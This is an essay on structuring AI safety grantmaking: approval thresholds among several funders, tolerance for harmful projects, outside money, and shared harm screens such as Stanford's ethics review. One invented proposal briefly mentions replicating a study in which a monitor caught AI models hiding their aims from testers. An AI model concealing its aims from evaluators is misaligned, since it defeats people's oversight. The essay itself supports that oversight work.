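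Other research examines whether people searching for the truth should share everything they learn. In Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated scientists choose between an old method whose success rate they know and a new one that may be better or worse. Those who think the new method is better try it and see how often it works. Every scientist also sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. If everyone comes to think the new method is worse, nobody tries it again, so the group never finds out if it was wrong.

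Zollman found that groups in which each member saw only a few others' results reached the truth more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone saw everything. A simplified example with a single round of trials shows why. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. Ten teams each try the new method 100 times and give up on it if it succeeds less than half the time. If each team looks only at its own results, it has a 38% chance of giving up. On average, about four teams will do so, but the chance that all ten will is less than one in 10,000. If the teams pool their 1,000 trials, they have better information, but there is still a 25% chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half of them and all ten teams give up.

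Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applies the idea to stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and it took about three decades for the theory to return and be proven correct. The paper also finds that either stubbornness or poor communication can preserve variety, but that a group with both keeps its disagreements for too long.

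*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the numbers in Zollman's model and found that sharing less helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that the group is small, each test yields little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. In easier cases, more communication did no harm and got the group to the truth faster. Likewise, in the simplified example, if the new method works 60% of the time, a team has less than a 2% chance of being misled by its own 100 trials, and ten teams that pool their results have practically none.

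Choosing between research directions in AI safety probably counts as hard, because there are few large funders, results are scarce and ambiguous, and nobody can say by how much one direction beats another. But in the model, trying a poor method wastes little more than time. That leaves out the danger that matters most for the network-attack test, which is that the project could hurt people. If one funder knows of such a danger, it would be perverse to keep it from the others to preserve variety.

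Funders can share warnings of harm at once but hold back their rankings of promising work until everyone has made a first estimate. By default, the Commons shows each evaluator's ranking to all the funders and other evaluators. Habryka could keep the comments open and hide the rankings until each evaluator has entered one.

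## How to fit the structure to the kind of project

The best approval rule depends on how many proposals are harmful and how much damage a harmful project does compared with the benefit of a good one. Both vary so much between kinds of project that one rule can't suit them all.

### How much harm each rule can tolerate

Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful, a harmful project does L times as much harm as a good one does good, and funders make errors independently. A single funder funds 84.1% of good projects and 15.9% of harmful ones. If there are five funders and any of them can fund a project alone, 99.99% of good projects and 57.8% of harmful ones get funded. Out of ten proposals, the five funders fund 9 × (0.9999 − 0.8413) = 1.43 more good projects than the single funder, and 0.578 − 0.159 = 0.42 more harmful ones. They do better only if 0.42 × L is less than 1.43, so L must be below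 3.4.

Requiring two approvals out of five adds almost as many good projects (9 × (0.9972 − 0.8413) = 1.40) but only 0.022 harmful ones. This rule beats a single funder until L reaches 63.

For any share of harmful proposals, the break-even value is

L* = (good proposals per harmful one) × (extra share of good projects funded) / (extra share of harmful projects funded).

| Harmful proposals | Any one of five | Any one, errors correlated at 0.5 | Two of five | Two of five, errors correlated at 0.5 |
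|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |
| One in four | 1.1 | 1.7 | 21 | 6 |
| One in ten | 3.4 | 5 | 63 | 19 |
| One in 100 | 37 | 56 | 690 | 210 |

The figure of 63 is sensitive to small changes because it comes from dividing by a very small number. If the funders' errors correlate at 0.5, it drops to 19. A majority vote of the five has no break-even point, since it funds more good projects and fewer harmful ones than a single funder does, with or without that correlation. The comparison with a single funder matters mainly when a donor can't get five people to read every proposal.

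If she can, L also determines how many of the five funders should have to approve. Each approval still multiplies the odds that a project is good by 5.3, each refusal divides them by 5.3, and the funders should pay whenever the resulting odds exceed L. If one proposal in ten is harmful and the funders' errors are independent, one approval is enough when L is below 0.06, two when it is below 1.7, three when it is below 48, and four when it is below about 1,340.

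These figures apply when funders' errors grow in proportion to the damage. If the errors stay the same size, every rule can tolerate more harm than the table shows.

Nobody has measured what share of AI safety proposals are harmful. A donor could get a rough figure by asking several people to read the last 50 proposals and count the ones they would have paid to prevent.

### Three proposals

Three invented proposals show how much the best funding structure can vary by project. The first is from a researcher who wants $30,000 to repeat an experiment in which a monitoring method caught AI models hiding their aims from testers. If the work goes badly, it wastes money and may produce a misleading result, which another replication could correct. Dozens of people could each pay for it alone. It helps to have funders with different views, because one who believes the first result has little reason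 to pay for a check on it. Suppose one in 100 such proposals is harmful and does half as much harm as a good one does good.

The second group wants $2 million to campaign for a law requiring outside tests of powerful AI models before release. One funder could pay for the whole campaign. A clumsy campaign could tie the cause to one political party, which would affect other groups long after the advertising stopped. Using a variety of messengers helps somewhat, since different audiences trust different ones. But if one campaign in four is harmful and does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the harm cancels out the good on average.

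The third team asks for $50 million to start a company that would train frontier models, the most capable ones, more carefully than its rivals. The company might try a different approach to safety, but it would also be another competitor, and it might speed up a race or release something dangerous. Its first backers couldn't undo that once it had its own investors, staff and models. One rich funder could get it started alone. Suppose half of such proposals are harmful, and that the harm from a bad one is 50 times the benefit of a good one.

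The table gives the average value per proposal under each rule, where a good project of that kind is worth 1.

| Rule | Replication | Campaign | Company | Company, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 0.83 | 0.51 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Any one of five | 0.99 | 0.32 | −14 | −9.9 |
| Two of five | 0.99 | 0.61 | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| Three of five | 0.96 | 0.70 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Four of five | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.34 | −0.8 |
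| All five | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.08 |

For the replication, requiring one approval works about as well as requiring two, so one is better because it is faster. A regrantor should be able to fund it on the day she reads the proposal. *Regranting in 2026* describes a similar case, Neuronpedia, which began with one backer and an idea for a game. It became a tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use to study how models work internally, and four other funders later supported it.

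A small research grant isn't always safe, though. The same article lists $190,000 from one backer, Dan Hendrycks, for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark for which paid consultants developed 3,600 questions. Research can also do harm by speeding up other research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a hypothetical philanthropist who makes science more productive, perhaps by paying an organisation to replicate important work, and so brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer bioweapons. The damage could exceed all the benefits. One $30,000 experiment adds very little to that danger unless it is itself dangerous. A replication that trained a model to break into networks would need the same caution as the network-attack test.

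The campaign does best under majority rule, but some funders may vote against it because they dislike the law, and counting those votes would let the larger camp stop the smaller one. It would be better for the panel to vote only on whether the campaign would damage other people's work, and for each funder to decide whether to support the cause.

For the company, requiring four approvals out of five produces a gain if the funders err independently. If their errors correlate at 0.5, every rule does more harm than good on average, even unanimity, and the funders should refuse all such companies. They could reconsider if they found reviewers whose errors were mostly independent of their own. Setting L at 50 is a guess, but with half the proposals harmful and errors correlated at 0.5, unanimous approval does more harm than good whenever L exceeds about 39. Someone who thinks a bad frontier company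 could contribute to a catastrophe will easily set L that high.

### Money from outside the field

Safety funders can stop a project only if investors, companies, governments and other donors won't pay for it either. People who build risky technology often argue that somebody else would build it anyway. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) answers that others might do it "with a certain likelihood", which a funder can take into account when deciding whether to pay for a project.

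If outsiders would fund nine out of ten of the companies that safety funders refuse, refusals prevent only a tenth of the harm and lose only a tenth of the benefit. Each decision matters less, but L and the best approval rule stay the same. L changes only if outsiders are more willing to fund harmful companies than good ones, or the reverse. Suppose they would fund nine in ten of the harmful companies but only half of the good ones, perhaps because investors reward speed. Refusals would then prevent a tenth of the harm but lose half the benefit, so L would fall from 50 to 50 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 10.

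Safety funders have the least power over the projects they most need to stop, because a company that trains frontier models can raise money from investors by offering them a share of its profits. A replication study earns no profit for investors, so if safety funders wrongly refuse to fund one, it will probably never happen.

OpenAI shows how quickly outside money can replace a donor's. Elon Musk was its biggest initial donor, according to Fortune (2019). Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* reports that he promised roughly $1 billion and stopped paying after he left in 2018. OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019, and in July Microsoft put $1 billion into it, as Fortune reported. That was about 17 months after Musk left. Accounts of how much he had given range from $100 million in Semafor to about $38 million in Geo News' *Jury tosses Elon Musk's lawsuit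 against OpenAI, citing statute of limitations* (2026).

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk left after it refused to give him majority equity and full control, not because he judged it harmful. OpenAI also says it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. It published this account while Musk was suing it, and the jury rejected his case because he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whose story is right. Neither side disputes that other money replaced Musk's. The new money came with different conditions, because Microsoft was investing in a business.

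There seems to be no documented case, with names and reasons, of outsiders funding a project that AI safety funders had refused as harmful. The Future of Life Institute funded PauseAI US after Open Philanthropy refused to, but the institute is itself part of the field. Grantmakers have also described refused projects that other donors later funded, but they didn't name the projects, so nobody else can check what happened. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because funders seldom announce refusals and applicants have good reason to keep quiet about them.

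Medical research has better records. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* (Decullier, Huot and Chapuis, 2014) follows up hospital research projects that applied to the scheme in 2000. Of the 279 refused projects whose investigators replied, 73 (26%) reported other funding. About half of those got it from another year's round of the same scheme, and 37 got it elsewhere. Forty per cent of the refused projects started, compared with 90% of the funded ones. Some of the refused projects started with no declared funding, possibly using money left over from other work.

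An earlier French study, Decullier and Chapuis's *Impact of funding on biomedical research* (2006), found that a third of the investigators who replied had applied to several funders at once. Six of the seven who approached private companies got money, and four of those six had no grant from the committee whose decisions the study followed.

A French committee usually refuses a project because others are better, and few hospital studies can make an investor rich. So 26% may be far too low for a frontier company and too high for an obscure safety experiment. But the same method would be easy to apply to AI safety. An adviser could follow refused projects for two years and record which ones found money inside the field and which found it outside.

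When outside investors are likely to fund a project, dissuading them may do more good than refusing to fund it. The funders could explain the danger to those investors, or ask a government to regulate the activity. They could also invest in return for enforceable safety conditions, but they would then have to show that the benefit of the conditions outweighed the help their money gave the company.

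### A common screen followed by free choice

Funders could keep most of their independence by agreeing to one check for serious harm and letting each fund anything that passes. Suppose three screeners read every proposal that somebody wants to fund, and block it if at least two of them rate it below −1. If the screeners' errors are independent of each other and of the funders' errors, the chance that at least one of five funders funds the network-attack test falls from 57.8% to 29%, while a good project worth +1 still gets money 99.8% of the time.

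The screen works better against worse projects. If a project is worth −3 and everyone's errors are three times as large, the screen cuts its chance of getting money from 57.8% to 9%. A two-out-of-five rule would leave both this project and the milder one at 18%. So the screen suits a field that can tolerate mild mistakes but wants to prevent serious ones. But if the screeners made exactly the same errors as the funders, they would block nothing that any funder wanted to fund, because a project that looks better than zero to everyone also looks better than −1.

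Stanford University has run a screen of this sort since 2020. Under the Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply to the university's AI institute must describe how their work could harm society and what they will do about it. The institute first selects the proposals it wants to fund, judging them on merit (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). At least two panellists then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and another with a different background. The institute releases no money until the review is over, but it keeps the final decision.

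In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones for further work, and eventually supported every one. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised risks that the researchers had missed. Of the small-project researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their design. Their funding had just depended on the panel, and some had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so they may have been kinder to it than most applicants would be.

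By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that its tool could also help someone design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for help. This led the panel to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine, which a plain yes or no would not have done.

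The review shows that screening can improve projects without stopping many of them, but not that it can identify projects that ought to stop. The 41 approvals could mean that every plan had become acceptable or that the panel was too lenient, and Bernstein and colleagues didn't follow the projects long enough to find out. Panellists disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection.

AI safety funders would also have to agree on who runs the screen. If Coefficient ran it, the dominant funder would gain a veto over everyone else's money. A small body paid for by several funders would be safer, with screeners who serve fixed terms and mostly come from outside the field. A funder should need a second funder's approval to overrule this body, because the screen wouldn't restrain any funder that could overrule it alone.

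The screeners would also make errors, and somebody would have to look for them. The funders could slip in old proposals whose harmful results are now known, to see how many the screeners pass. To find good projects that the screeners blocked, the funders could send a random sample of blocked proposals to a second panel chosen by different people. Applicants should be able to appeal to that panel too. If it keeps clearing one type of project, such as political campaigns, the screeners probably share a bias against it.

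A participant in *Discussion about AI safety funding* proposed a lighter option, in which a trusted third party would know about every refusal and a funder considering a project could ask to speak to those who had turned it down. This costs little and doesn't stop anyone from funding a project. The participant preferred it to an open database because the database would also show risky proposals to funders who like risk, and particularly feared entrepreneurs entering the field and "throwing money at projects without concern for downsides". But those entrepreneurs are the least likely to ask, so the third party would mainly help careful newcomers, and the field would still need a way to reach the careless ones.

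Another mixed system would let regrantors fund low-risk work, such as replications, training courses and data collection, on their own judgment, but require several approvals for work on cyberattacks, biology or new AI companies. This would capture much of the benefit of variety at little risk, but the boundary will be hard to draw by subject. A course can teach people to attack networks, and a cybersecurity project may only repair old software. It would be better to sort projects by whether somebody could undo the harm they might cause. A good record with safe grants also wouldn't show that the same regrantors could be trusted with dangerous ones.

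### Warning signs and the records that reveal them

A funding structure that lets too many projects through produces different signs from one that blocks too many. Most of these signs don't appear in an ordinary list of grants.

| Sign | Likely failure | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants go ahead after several funders called them harmful | Too permissive | Each refusal, with its reason |
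| Applicants succeed mainly by asking more people | Too permissive | Every funder approached, in order |
| Nobody pays for projects that the largest funder refused | Too restrictive | What happened to refused projects after two years |
| Refused projects that found money do as well as funded ones | Too restrictive | Results for both groups, judged by outsiders |
| Proposals become more alike each year | Too restrictive | All applications, and ideas that people dropped before applying |
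| The screen passes everything, or blocks one kind of project | Either | Each screener's score before discussion |

The reason for a refusal matters because other donors will guess at it. According to *GiveWell for AI safety*, would-be donors worry that a project may not be worthwhile if the large funders haven't supported it. A record with a few fixed reasons (harmful, weak, outside our remit, not read in time) would stop other donors from assuming that a foundation had judged a project bad when it had only been too busy to read the proposal.

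Wrong approvals are hard to detect from results alone. If one proposal in ten is harmful, about 2% of a single funder's grants will be harmful, compared with 6% when any one of five independent funders can fund a proposal alone. In a sample of 50 grants, that means one harmful project compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Funders would have to pool several hundred grants to see the difference clearly, and agree on which ones did harm.

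Wrong refusals are easier to trace if someone looks for them. Out of 90 good proposals, a single funder refuses about 14, while a five-member panel that needs only two yes votes refuses almost none. But the Good Science Project points out that government agencies almost never show what they reject, so researchers can't answer even simple questions about science funding.

Publishing everything would solve only part of the problem. Manifund publishes its regrantors' grants and has advised people to take any that are unsuitable for publication to other funders. That is sensible for each grant, but it leaves the riskiest ones out of the public record. An outsider could check those only if funders kept private files of the same kind and shared them.
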